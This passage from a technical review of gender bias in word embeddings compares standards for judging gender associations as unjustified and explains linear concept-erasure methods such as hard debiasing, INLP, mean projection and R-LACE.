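A hand filter like that of Bolukbasi and colleagues is therefore necessary, but it depends on the annotators' judgment. Bartl and Leavy criticize hand-made lists for this, and add that such lists go out of date and leave unlisted words unexamined. The lists they found in earlier work on gender bias ranged from two to about 120 words. Their own annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So people mostly agree on which words are gendered by definition, and the lists differ mainly in their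 borderline words. Those words matter more in this test than in most others because it selects the words with the strongest gender association, and a borderline word such as "bra" or "hero" is far more likely to be among them than an average word is.

### First names

Names don't fit either group well. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave crowd workers "Jane" as an example of a word that is female by definition, yet none of the 218 words is a first name. Names are capitalized in the Google News embedding, so the filter had already removed them. In an all-lowercase embedding, the same filter keeps "jane", which then counts as neutral unless someone has listed it as gendered.

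For tests of association with mathematics, science and the arts, Gonen and Goldberg represent the two genders by names such as Amy and John rather than by words such as "girl" and "brother", because the debiasing methods handle inherently gendered words well. They had to return to the full vocabulary because the reduced one lacked some of the words they needed. Using names makes the test stricter only if one accepts that a name should keep its gender while "science" should have none.

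### Excluding whole sentences

In a contextual model, a word's vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so excluding only the explicitly gendered words isn't enough. The vector for "nurse" in "the nurse said she was tired" may indicate a woman because of "she", even if the model has no stereotype about nurses. Levy and colleagues tested an eraser on BERT vectors for the sentences of GUM, a collection of annotated English texts. They excluded every sentence that contained an explicitly gendered word, because the other words in the sentence could legitimately take on gender from it.

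The words with the strongest remaining bias suggest that this worked. The female-biased ones include "lipstick", "skirts", "pink" and "singer", and the male-biased ones include "president", "engineer", "captain" and "fatal". None of the examples is as obviously gendered as "mums". But the method depends on how complete the list is, and a single unlisted word now affects a whole sentence. Levy and colleagues mention "man" and "queen" as excluded words but don't mention first names. If names stayed in, "engineer" could still take on gender from "Mary" in the same sentence.

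Excluding "he", "she", "his" and "her" also removes a large share of the sentences about particular people from the test. The remaining sentences are suitable for finding associations that BERT attaches to a word without any gender cue, but an application that processes biographies or letters would mostly handle sentences of the kind that were removed.

### The GloVe test set keeps the gendered words

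One of the most influential tests keeps explicitly gendered words, although the custom is to exclude them. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in GloVe and labelled those furthest along the he–she direction as male-biased or female-biased. They mention no step that removes explicitly gendered words, and the command their code repository gives for preparing the vocabulary includes the options "keep-inherently-gendered" and "keep-names".

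The appendix confirms that such words were in the vocabulary. A random sample of 40 words includes "himself", whose nearest neighbours were "him", "herself" and "his" before erasure and "herself", "oneself" and "he" afterwards. First names changed much more, and their new neighbours were largely surnames and places that occur with them. The nearest neighbours of "robert" had been "richard", "william" and "james", but after erasure the nearest was "pattinson", after the actor. Those of "emma" changed from "emily", "lucy" and "sarah" to "grint", "frain" and "watson", and "sophia" ended up next to "hagia".

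The labelled set has 7,500 words for each gender, and explicitly gendered words such as "himself" are almost certainly among them, since they lie far along the he–she direction. But even if all 446 words on the lists of Zhao and colleagues were included, they would make up only 3% of the 15,000. First names could easily be more numerous. The GloVe test set in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* draws on the same number of frequent words and is nearly the same size, so it was probably built the same way and has the same mixture of words.

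Keeping explicitly gendered words in the test set is reasonable when testing erasure, and Ravfogel and colleagues apply their projection to the entire vocabulary. This isn't debiasing in Bolukbasi and colleagues' sense, although the paper describes it that way, because the projection removes gender from "himself" as well as "nurse". If a probe falls to chance on this set, linear gender information is gone from a mixture of stereotypes, names and pronouns, which is a different result from the same score on a vocabulary without explicitly gendered words.

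## When a remaining gender association counts as unjustified

After researchers have set the explicitly gendered words aside, "nurse" still lies on the "she" side of the gender direction and "captain" on the "he" side. Levy and colleagues call what is left *unjustified* gender bias. That is a moral verdict, yet nobody has judged the words one by one. It rests on an argument that papers on erasure seldom write out:

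1. A word that is not gendered by definition has no gender in its meaning.
2. A gender association that is not part of a word's meaning is unjustified.
3. So any gender association in a neutral-listed word is unjustified, and a good eraser removes it.

The conclusion follows only if the list contains every word that is gendered by definition, and the published lists are not quite complete. Even with a complete list, the argument would fit some words better than others. It fits "nurse" best, since a nurse can be of any gender and a program that assumes otherwise will be wrong about some nurses.

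### Words that strain the argument

"Beard" is on the hand-made list, although the rule for doubtful words would make it neutral. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had followed that rule, the closeness of "beard" to "he" would count as unjustified bias, even though it reflects little more than who grows beards. So an association can fall outside a strict definition and still be unobjectionable. This happens in practice with "bra", which the clothing rule does make neutral. The fact that people of every gender wear any given garment shows only that the association has exceptions, as most accurate generalizations do.

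Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that nursing as a profession is gender neutral, whereas only women nurse babies. A static embedding gives both senses of "nursing" one vector, whose female component mixes a stereotype with a biological fact, so a projection removes both or neither. A contextual model could give the two senses different vectors, but someone would then have to decide sentence by sentence which occurrences to exempt.

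The argument also implies nothing about words that are gendered by definition, yet the test treats all their gender associations as justified. When a program paired one such word, "housewife", with "shopkeeper" as the female and male versions of the same thing, nine of ten crowd workers called the pair a stereotype. Exempting "housewife" from debiasing keeps that stereotype as well as the gender in the word's definition.

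"Grandfather" raises a different problem because its meaning as a verb, to exempt existing cases from a new rule, has nothing to do with gender. After removing gender from neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues apply a second step, called equalizing, which makes the two words of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ only along the gender direction. Every neutral word is then equally close to both. This corrects "babysit", which lies much closer to "grandmother" and which they consider a case of bias. But it also removes the information that makes "to grandfather a regulation" more likely than "to grandmother a regulation". They mention this drawback and offer a milder method that keeps more of the original distances. The difference between a male word and its female counterpart can therefore include both a stereotype and a distinction unrelated to gender.

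One can also reject the idea that definitions settle what a word means. Bryson (2016), a co-author of the study that compared occupation words with employment figures, argues in a blog post that if a word's meaning is how people use it, then all its associations are part of its meaning, not only those in the dictionary. Word embeddings are built on that view of meaning. On this view, gender is part of the meaning of "nurse" as long as people write mostly about female nurses. Someone who accepts this can still object to the association, but not on the grounds that it lies outside the word's meaning.

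Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (the study's later title), use "bias" for any association, including the one between flowers and pleasantness, and "prejudice" for the unacceptable ones. Bias in their sense is identical to meaning, so removing all of it would leave nothing usable. This distinction seems better than separating definitional associations from all others, but it gives no procedure for identifying prejudices.

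### Direct and indirect bias

Before anyone can judge an association, someone has to measure it. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Direct bias is an association between a neutral word and gender itself, as when "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". For a set N of neutral words and the gender direction g, they define it as

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over all words w in N

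where |N| is the number of words and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1 it is the average size of the cosine between a word and the gender direction. With c = 0 every word that has any gender component at all counts fully, which they suggest for settings such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. For 327 occupations and c = 1 they get 0.08 and conclude that many occupations have a substantial gender component. Some do, but the average itself is modest, since two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05.

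Researchers have often used such measures because they are straightforward and geometrically grounded, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). However, the results can change with the choice of word pair or the form of the word being scored. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions with each of the ten standard word pairs separately. Only about a quarter of the professions were given the same gender by all ten pairs. By one measure, "surgeon" is male with the pair she–he and female with woman–man. With she–he, the ordinary projection makes "surgeon" male and "surgeons" female, though gender stereotypes about surgeons don't differ between the singular and the plural.

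A word's gender association can reverse from one word pair to another because the pairs' difference vectors point in different directions. The ten vectors have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is high for word vectors but still means an angle of 60°, so a word can easily lie on the male side of one and the female side of another. This happens most readily to words near the middle, so a test that uses only the most strongly gendered words avoids many such reversals. Averaging over the ten pairs should also help. The size of the scores is unstable too. On average, switching from one pair to another moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation about two thirds of the time. It is hard to judge whether the association of a word like "surgeon" is justified when the choice of word pair determines whether that association is male or female.

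Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because both receptionists and softball have female associations. To measure how much of such a similarity is due to gender, they take two vectors w and v of length 1 and remove the gender component from each, which leaves w⊥ = w − (w·g)g and likewise v⊥. They rescale these to length 1 and compare the new similarity with the old one:

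β(w, v) = (w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)) / (w·v)

Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.4 and each has a gender component of 0.5 on the "she" side. Gender contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves w⊥·v⊥ = 0.15. Without their gender components, both vectors have length √0.75, so the rescaled similarity is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2. Then β = (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5, so gender accounts for half of the similarity.

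For "softball", β is 67% with "receptionist", 38% with "homemaker" and 35% with "waitress". For "football", it is 42% with "maestro" and 31% with "businessman". β is gender's share of the similarity between two words, so it can be high even when gender adds little similarity. For example, if two words have gender components of 0.25 each and a similarity of only 0.09, β is 67%, although removing gender lowers their similarity by just 0.06.

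β is useful because it doesn't count every similarity between two male-leaning words as gender bias. "Footballer" and "football" both have a strong male lean, but β is only 2%, because footballers play football. "Pitcher" and "softball" have a β of −1%, so they are marginally more similar without the gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues make the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both strongly male-biased but are similar for good reasons unrelated to gender. A measure that only counted the male-biased words near "mathematician" would count "geometry" as evidence of bias.

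β is limited because it measures gender only along g. "Bookkeeper" was the second most extreme occupation on the softball side, with a β of 20%, and was still fourth after debiasing. "Cleric" is close to "football", and by this measure gender accounts for 2% of the similarity. It isn't obvious what else connects softball with bookkeeping or football with the clergy. The similarities might be noise, or gender might also be represented in other directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth exists for indirect bias. Even a perfect β would measure only how much gender contributes to a similarity, not whether that contribution is justified. Gender presumably contributes to the similarity between "uterus" and "ovarian cancer", and nobody would want to remove that contribution.

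### What people call a stereotype

One can also ask people instead of consulting a dictionary. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers whether each of the top 150 she–he pairs that their program generated from the original embedding made sense as an analogy, and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. By the published count, 72 pairs got at least five votes as appropriate analogies, and 29 got at least five as stereotypes. The pair "midwife" and "doctor" got ten votes for stereotype, and "sewing" and "carpentry" got nine.

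The number of pairs counted as stereotypes depends on the vote threshold. In the full list of ratings, 29 pairs have six or more votes and 38 have five or more, so the figure of 29 seems to use a stricter threshold than the one stated. The pair bra–pants got exactly five votes, so it counts as a stereotype only under the lower threshold. The similar pair bras–trousers got four and counts under neither. A pair can also be rated both appropriate and a stereotype, since six workers called hairdresser–barber appropriate and five called it a stereotype.

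Nine workers labeled nurse–surgeon a stereotype, but the instructions had already given doctor–nurse as an example of one. *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that workers chose "stereotype" in 21% of individual judgments and "nonsense" in 32%.

Zhang and colleagues go further and reject analogies as evidence of bias. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so subtracting one from "computer programmer" and adding the other hardly moves the vector, and the answer will be a word that was already close to "computer programmer". "Homemaker" has a cosine of 0.50 with "computer programmer", compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs. The same arithmetic yields "man is to apple as woman is to apples". When they applied it to the first word in each of 550 pairs unrelated to gender, such as countries and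 their capitals, it returned the second word 22% of the time.

This is a good objection to the analogy about programmers and homemakers, but it is weaker against the 150 rated pairs. The program ranked those pairs by how well their difference matched she − he, and closeness alone would not have put them at the top. Nearly half were ordinary gender pairs such as queen–king, so the method does find gender. The ratings are decent evidence of what Americans recognized as a stereotype in 2016. However, the raters voted on pairs, while the test set for an eraser consists of single words, and the votes for a word may depend on its partner. "Diva" received seven votes when paired with "superstar", but might have received a different number when paired with "tenor".

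### What is true of the world

Caliskan and colleagues call some associations veridical, meaning that they reflect facts. Their main example is that the gender scores of occupation words closely match the share of women in each occupation. By this standard, the female association of "nurse" is justified because most nurses are women, and an association is unjustified only if it exaggerates or contradicts the facts.

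The correlation of 0.90 between occupations' gender scores and their percentages of women doesn't show whether the embedding exaggerates. Doubling every occupation's gender score would leave the correlation unchanged. Occupations with more women tend to have higher scores, but nobody has a scale for converting the score for "nurse" into the percentage of nurses who are women.

Even an accurate association can cause mistakes when a program applies it to a particular person. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned two sentences with this pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Of the 50 occupations they tested, most came out as "he" and about a quarter as "she", and the gender association of each occupation's word vector predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. A translation program that always picks the more common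 gender gets every exception wrong, however accurate its statistics. The gender differences that an association accurately reflects may also result from past injustice, as Caliskan and colleagues note, and accuracy is then a weak justification for keeping it.

They conclude that remedies have to fit the application. If a program evaluates job applicants, stereotypes about occupations are bad. If it uses historical job advertisements to infer whether more men or women did the work, those same associations are the information it needs. For this reason they are sceptical of debiasing, which they call "fairness through blindness" because it changes how a system represents the world instead of how it acts. They prefer systems that represent the inequality, with explicit rules against acting on it. In 2016 they had no algorithm for this and said it would take a long research program.

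### What the training text contains

An embedding could also add gender associations that are missing from its text. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) set out to distinguish these from associations already in the text, which required a measure that means the same thing in the text and in the vectors. They argue that the usual measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is unsuitable. Caliskan and colleagues had used it to link men's names to careers. Its effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. If each group has only one word, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible, however small the difference is. The sign can also depend on which gendered words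 are used, since "door" comes out as more male than "curtain" with "masculine" and "feminine" but more female with "man" and "woman". Tests with eight words in each group are less fragile, but a large effect size still need not mean a large association.

Their own measure is the projection of a word vector, at its original length, onto the difference between two gendered words such as "man" and "woman". If the embedding reproduced the statistics of its text perfectly, this projection would be proportional to

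log [p(w | man) / p(w | woman)]

where p(w | woman) is the probability of finding the word w near "woman". The logarithm is zero if w is equally likely near both. They computed the value expected from the text and the actual value in the embedding, averaged over ten gender pairs, for a word2vec model trained on Wikipedia. Negative numbers are female:

| Word or group | In the text | In the embedding |
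|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 other words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The embedding strengthened the gender association of stereotyped words and of words gendered by definition, but on average did not change that of other words. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to shared contexts, which move "nurse" closer to "woman" even where the two words don't occur together. The absolute values depend on two constants that they had to estimate, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the size of any single increase.

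If an association is unjustified only to the extent that it is stronger in the embedding than in the text, then about four fifths of the female association of "nurse" is unjustified. But so is more than half of the female association of "queen", which nobody wants to remove. "Doctor" would need no correction, since its association is weaker in the embedding than in the text. This standard usefully separates the effect of the training method from that of the writers, but it doesn't identify the associations that people object to, and it doesn't correct for prejudice in the text itself.

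"Hormonal" is in the table because Ethayarajh and colleagues drew their 200 other words at random from outside their two lists and expected them to be gender-neutral. But it has a stronger female association than the average stereotyped word. Researchers treat many more such words as neutral when they define neutral words as whatever is not on a list.

They also prove that removing all the difference vectors of a set of gender pairs from every other word gives the same result as training on a text in which each word is equally associated with both members of each pair. This holds only if the embedding reproduces its text exactly and its geometry meets some conditions. It covers only the chosen pairs, so removing man–woman guarantees nothing about policeman–policewoman. Their definition of an unbiased word, as they acknowledge, does not distinguish socially acceptable associations from unacceptable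 ones, so "queen" counts as biased just as "nurse" does.

To spare "queen", they therefore needed another way to decide which words to leave alone. They computed one direction from gender pairs such as man–woman and another from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife, and debiased a word only if it lay further along the stereotype direction than along the gender direction. This kept 94.9% of the strongly gendered appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. With the extended word list of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which includes "wolf cub" and "au lait", the same projection kept only 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones. The comparison probably overstates the new rule's advantage, since the stereotype direction comes from the same kind of analogies that the test counts. The difference is still very large, and it comes entirely from the choice of words to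 debias. The stereotyped pairs come from the lists of Bolukbasi and colleagues, so the new rule still depends on the crowd workers' judgments.

### What does harm

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that calling something bias is always a value judgment, and that researchers should explain which system behaviors are harmful, how, to whom and why. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them on embeddings. About a third gave no apparent moral reason for their concern, and 16% gave a vague motivation or none. As an example of vagueness, they cite Kaneko and Bollegala's wish that no system should discriminate against people based on demographic attributes, which doesn't specify what would count as discrimination by a system.

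"Language (Technology) is Power," a survey of research on bias in language processing, distinguishes harms of allocation, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from harms of representation, where it demeans a group or ignores its existence. Thirty of the surveyed papers mentioned harms of allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite as their motivation imagined effects on other systems that they didn't measure, such as a search engine ranking John's page above Mary's.

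By this standard, whether a gender association in a word vector is justified depends on how the vector is used. The association of "bra" with women is useful in a clothes shop's search function, but the association of "nurse" with women is harmful when a program ranks applicants for a nursing job. The harm need not be material, since Blodgett and colleagues argue that how a system represents people matters even if no one loses a job over it. Even this harm, though, requires an output that someone sees, such as a search result or a translation.

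Recent work on language models measures bias in their outputs. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gives a model a prompt that contains a concept with a female or male association, and a matched control prompt without it. It measures bias as how much more often the model answers with the stereotyped gender when the concept is present. This measure is closer than a projection to what a user would notice, but it still counts every shift towards the stereotype as bias, whether or not the shift would hurt anyone.

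### The same words under five standards

The next table applies the standards to seven words. The votes show how many of ten crowd workers chose "stereotype", and the training-text figures give the size of the association first in the text and then in the embedding. No study has rated the words for frequency or harm in this way, so the entries in those two columns come from applying the standard and are open to dispute.

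| Word | Dictionary definition | Crowd votes | Real-world frequency | Beyond the training text | Harm in a given use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | Unjustified | 9 (with "surgeon") | Justified, if not exaggerated | Mostly unjustified (0.190, 1.047) | Harmful in hiring, useful for studying old job advertisements |
| queen | Justified | 0 (with "king") | Justified | Partly unjustified (0.365, 0.826) | Rarely harmful |
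| housewife | Justified | 9 (with "shopkeeper") | Justified | Not measured | Harmful where it ties women to housework |
| beard | Justified, with exceptions | 2 (with "wig") | Justified | Not measured | Rarely harmful |
| bra | Unjustified under the clothing rule | 5 (with "pants") | Justified | Not measured | Useful in a clothes shop |
| nursing | Depends on the sense | Not rated | Justified, if not exaggerated | Not measured | Harmful in hiring, useful in advice on babies |
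| grandfather (verb) | Unjustified, but the list exempts the word | Not rated | Unjustified | Not measured | Rarely harmful |

Even the gender association of "nurse" counts as unjustified only with qualifications. The definition and the crowd workers' judgments agree on this word, which is probably why it appears in so many papers. They disagree about "housewife", and the crowd workers are split on "bra".

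Nobody has found an easy way to sort a whole vocabulary by whether each word's gender association is harmful. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, grouped the words of four embeddings into clusters by topic and listed the most male and most female words in each. In one cluster from the news embedding, the male words included steaks and pizzas, and the female words included cupcakes and blueberry pie. Another cluster consisted of the names of basketball players. In an embedding trained on biomedical papers, the female words included terms for examinations of the uterus, and the male words included a term for inflammation of the seminal vesicles.

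All the clusters passed a test of statistical significance, but this was almost inevitable because Chaloner and Maldonado had selected the words by the same score that the test used. They acknowledge that the lists mix harmless and harmful words, and they left separating the two to future work. A probe or a projection can't separate them either, since it may give the same result for the gender of a basketball player's name and the gender of "cupcakes".

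### Fitting the list to the application

Bolukbasi and colleagues say that one should ideally customize the choice of neutral words for each application, and they concede that gender associations could capture useful statistics in some applications. But since machine learning may amplify stereotypes, they recommend that one "err on the side of neutrality" and use the debiased vectors as much as possible. They answer the objection that embeddings merely reflect society by saying that computer systems should at least not make matters worse.

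This is a sensible policy for someone who has to release an embedding without knowing how others will use it. If "bra" loses its female association, a shop's search results may get slightly worse, while a stereotype left in "nurse" could lose someone a job. Because the second harm is so much worse, one should remove the doubtful associations too. A shop that disagrees can put "bra" on its list. The reply also answers the objection that no single list is correct, since Bolukbasi and colleagues never claimed that one was.

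A customized list helps less with words whose vectors contain both justified and unjustified gender associations. It cannot keep the breastfeeding sense of "nursing" gendered while neutralizing the profession, or keep the link between "housewife" and women while removing the link to housework. Neutralizing a word may also do more harm than the example of a shop suggests, because removing an association can also remove other parts of the word's meaning.

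More importantly for erasure, the advice is about what to remove when in doubt, so it gives no reason to believe that everything removed was bias. Tests of erasers are usually not designed for a particular application, so there is nothing to fit the list to. They reuse a list made with web search in mind, including its preference for neutrality, and then use the remaining association as a score. Zhang and colleagues remark that it is unclear when a bias score is problematic. The test penalizes an eraser as much for leaving "skirts" near other female words as for leaving "engineer" near other male words, although someone choosing an eraser for a hiring system would care far more about "engineer".

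## How biased words are labelled and what linear erasers remove

To test an eraser on single words, researchers need thousands of words with gender labels, which would be tedious to assign by hand. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues took the labels from the embedding itself, and later papers on linear erasers reused the same words. This labelling method determines a linear probe's score before erasure and affects how many dimensions gender seems to have.

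### Labels from a single direction

The dataset consists of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for lower-case words. Ravfogel and colleagues ranked the 150,000 most common words by the score w·(he − she) and labelled the top 7,500 male-biased and the bottom 7,500 female-biased, so each class contains 5% of the ranked words. They added 7,500 neutral words, whose component in the gender direction is smaller than 0.03. They kept 30% of the 22,500 words for testing and used the rest to train and tune the classifiers.

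Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reused these words in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, but gave the cut-off for neutral words as a cosine of 0.3. This is probably a mistake, since almost any word would then count as neutral. The cut-off doesn't affect a probe that compares only male-biased with female-biased words.

A linear probe has to start at about 100% accuracy on these labels because a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. For any number t between the highest score in the female-biased class and the lowest score in the male-biased class, the rule "male-biased if w·(he − she) − t is positive" classifies all 15,000 words correctly. This rule is a linear classifier with weights he − she and constant −t. A probe can easily find a boundary that works because the 135,000 words with scores between the two classes are left out, so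 it can put the boundary slightly in the wrong place and still classify every test word correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues report 100% accuracy before erasure for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest words on either side. We learn very little about GloVe from this figure, because a linear probe should do about as well if someone labelled the 7,500 words at each end of the direction cat − table. The results after erasure are informative because the direction that defined the labels has been removed, so the probe has to rely on other information that correlates with them.

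### Four words on two axes

A small example with invented coordinates shows how another property can vary with the labels. The first axis represents gender. The second represents another property on which the same words happen to differ, such as how often they occur in sports reports.

| Word | Label | Original vector | Gender axis removed | Difference of means removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| captain | male-biased | (0.3, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.02, −0.01) |
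| rookie | male-biased | (0.2, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (−0.02, 0.01) |
| receptionist | female-biased | (−0.3, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) | (−0.02, 0.01) |
| hairdresser | female-biased | (−0.2, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0.02, −0.01) |

The labels are at least realistic. In the Google News embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues found "captain" among the occupations furthest towards "he", and "receptionist" and "hairdresser" among those furthest towards "she".

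Removing the gender axis sets every gender score to zero, but a linear probe can still separate the two groups with 100% accuracy, because the male-biased words have positive second coordinates and the female-biased words have negative ones.

Another option is to remove the direction in which the two groups differ on average. The male-biased words have their mean at (0.25, 0.55) and the female-biased words at (−0.25, −0.55), so the difference is d = (0.5, 1.1). For "captain", w·d = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.81 and d·d = 1.46, which gives

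w′ = w − (w·d / d·d) d = (0.3, 0.6) − 0.555 × (0.5, 1.1) ≈ (0.02, −0.01)

"Captain" and "hairdresser" now share one position, and "rookie" and "receptionist" share another. Each position holds one word of each class, so a linear probe can't do better than 50%. But values on the second axis, which used to run from −0.6 to 0.6, now run from −0.01 to 0.01, so the words have lost nearly everything that distinguished sport from other topics.

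If the second axis is only a proxy for gender, this is what a good eraser should do, but if it represents sport, the eraser has destroyed an unrelated property. The probe's accuracy is 50% in both cases. The example exaggerates the damage, because removing one of two dimensions takes away half the space, while a 300-dimensional GloVe vector would keep 299, but the ambiguity remains with more dimensions.

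### Hard debiasing

The oldest of the erasers in common use, the hard debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues, doesn't use labels for biased words. For each neutral-listed word, it removes the component along the gender direction g and scales the result back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / |w − (w·g)g|

Equalizing, the step for pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", starts from the mean μ of the two vectors and the part of that mean without gender, ν = μ − (μ·g)g. The new vectors are

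ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

with the sign depending on which side of the mean the word was on. Measuring the side from the pair's own mean matters for "male" and "female", because both lie on the "she" side and a method that only rescaled their gender components would give them the same vector.

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, propose dropping the lists and pairs and subtracting the component along g from every word vector, w′ = w − (w·g)g. They report that this works better than hard debiasing, that one direction is typically enough, and that common first names such as "john" and "amy" often give a better direction than gendered words do. Their original embedding completed the analogy "he is to she as captain is to" with "mrs", which changed to "lieutenant" after either hard debiasing or the projection.

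In the four-word example, both methods remove only the first axis. Hard debiasing makes the groups easier to tell apart, because scaling the vectors to length 1 puts the male-biased words at (0, 1) and the female-biased words at (0, −1). Whether this happens in a real embedding depends on how much of the rest of the space is correlated with the gender direction.

### Iterative nullspace projection

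In GloVe a great deal does. Ravfogel and colleagues removed the differences between all ten of the standard pairs, including he − she itself, and a linear probe still classified 80.7% of the words correctly. Their own method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns from the labels which directions to remove:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the current vectors.
2. Scale its weights to length 1, call the result u, and replace every vector x by x − (x·u)u.
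3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until the classifiers no longer beat the majority class or a set number of rounds is over.

After step 2, u is at right angles to every vector, so the old classifier gives all words the same score. The method is named after the nullspace, which is the set of vectors that a set of weights sends to zero. Each new classifier's direction must be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The result of all the rounds is again a single projection, which one can apply to words without labels.

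Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that removing u changes the distance between two words x and y by at most |x·u − y·u|. So two words that are equally male-biased along u stay exactly the same distance apart, while a strongly male-biased word and a strongly female-biased word can move much closer together.

INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3% in 35 rounds. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the embedding encodes gender in many subtle ways that people would find hard to imagine.

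But the comparison favours the learned directions. INLP selected them because they predict the labels, and the test then measured how well the remaining directions predict the same kind of labels on new words. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose the ten pairs to capture the meaning of gender, without seeing any labels. The number of directions removed may also differ. The INLP classifier distinguished three classes, and such a classifier normally has one set of weights per class, so ten rounds could have removed more than ten directions.

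### Removing the difference of means

INLP needs many rounds partly because it uses a support vector machine, whose boundary depends mainly on the words closest to it. Of the four words, "rookie" and "hairdresser" are the closest, so the first round removes the direction (0.2, 0.5). This moves both words to (0, 0) but leaves "captain" at (0.05, −0.02) and "receptionist" at (−0.05, 0.02), and a new linear probe classifies three of the four correctly. The second round removes the remaining direction, which puts all four words at (0, 0).

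Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain INLP's slowness in this way and propose mean projection, which removes the difference between the class means instead. They chose the mean because it depends on every word in the class. On the GloVe words, one step of mean projection lowered a linear probe's accuracy to 50.6%, whereas INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. With the neutral words as a third class, removing two directions lowered accuracy to about 34%, where chance is 33.3%. INLP needed 12 rounds for a similar result.

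A few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class, and the projection then fails. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also describe a version that uses the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that any boundary through it leaves as many words as possible on each side. They prove that, in the worst case, no single projection can cause substantially more classification errors. But finding the median in 300 dimensions takes too much computation, so they recommend the mean in practice.

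### R-LACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, formulate erasure as a game between a predictor and an eraser. For vectors xₙ with labels yₙ, the game is

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

where θ is the predictor's weights, P is a projection that removes k directions, and ℓ is the penalty for predicting yₙ from the score θ·Pxₙ. The predictor tries to make the total penalty small and the eraser tries to make it large. INLP also finds a good predictor in each round, but then simply removes that predictor's direction. It doesn't ask how well the next predictor will do.

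The difference is clearest when the predictor is a linear regression, a case that Ravfogel and colleagues solve exactly. Let X be the matrix with one word vector per row and y the list of labels, both centred on zero. The best direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between the vectors and the label. INLP would first remove the direction given by the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The direction that best predicts a label can be a poor one to remove. With labels of 1 for male-biased and −1 for female-biased, the four words have Xᵀy = (1, 2.2), the same direction as the difference of means. The regression weights are proportional to (−1, 1). They predict the labels perfectly, because the second coordinate minus the first is 0.3 for both male-biased words and −0.3 for both female-biased words. But removing the direction (−1, 1) leaves "captain" at (0.45, 0.45), "rookie" at (0.35, 0.35)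 and the other two words at the matching negative positions, so a linear probe would still have 100% accuracy.

For classification the game has no exact solution, and searching among projections is awkward because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") allows such mixtures during the search. A projection multiplies some directions by 1 and others by 0, and R-LACE also permits values in between, as long as they add up to a fixed total. It alternates small updates to θ and P, 50,000 of each in the GloVe experiment. Because these updates don't converge smoothly, Ravfogel and colleagues froze P at regular intervals, trained a fresh classifier until it stopped improving, and kept the P that gave this classifier the highest loss. They then converted that P into a proper projection. In a run with k = 6, the conversion changed little because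 the values were already close to 0 or 1.

The paper used the word set from *Null It Out* without the neutral words, which left 7,350 words for training, 3,150 for tuning and 4,500 for testing. Removing a single direction with the paper's method was enough to lower accuracy to almost 50%, and accuracy stayed near that level for every number of directions up to 20. INLP still left accuracy above chance after removing 20 directions.

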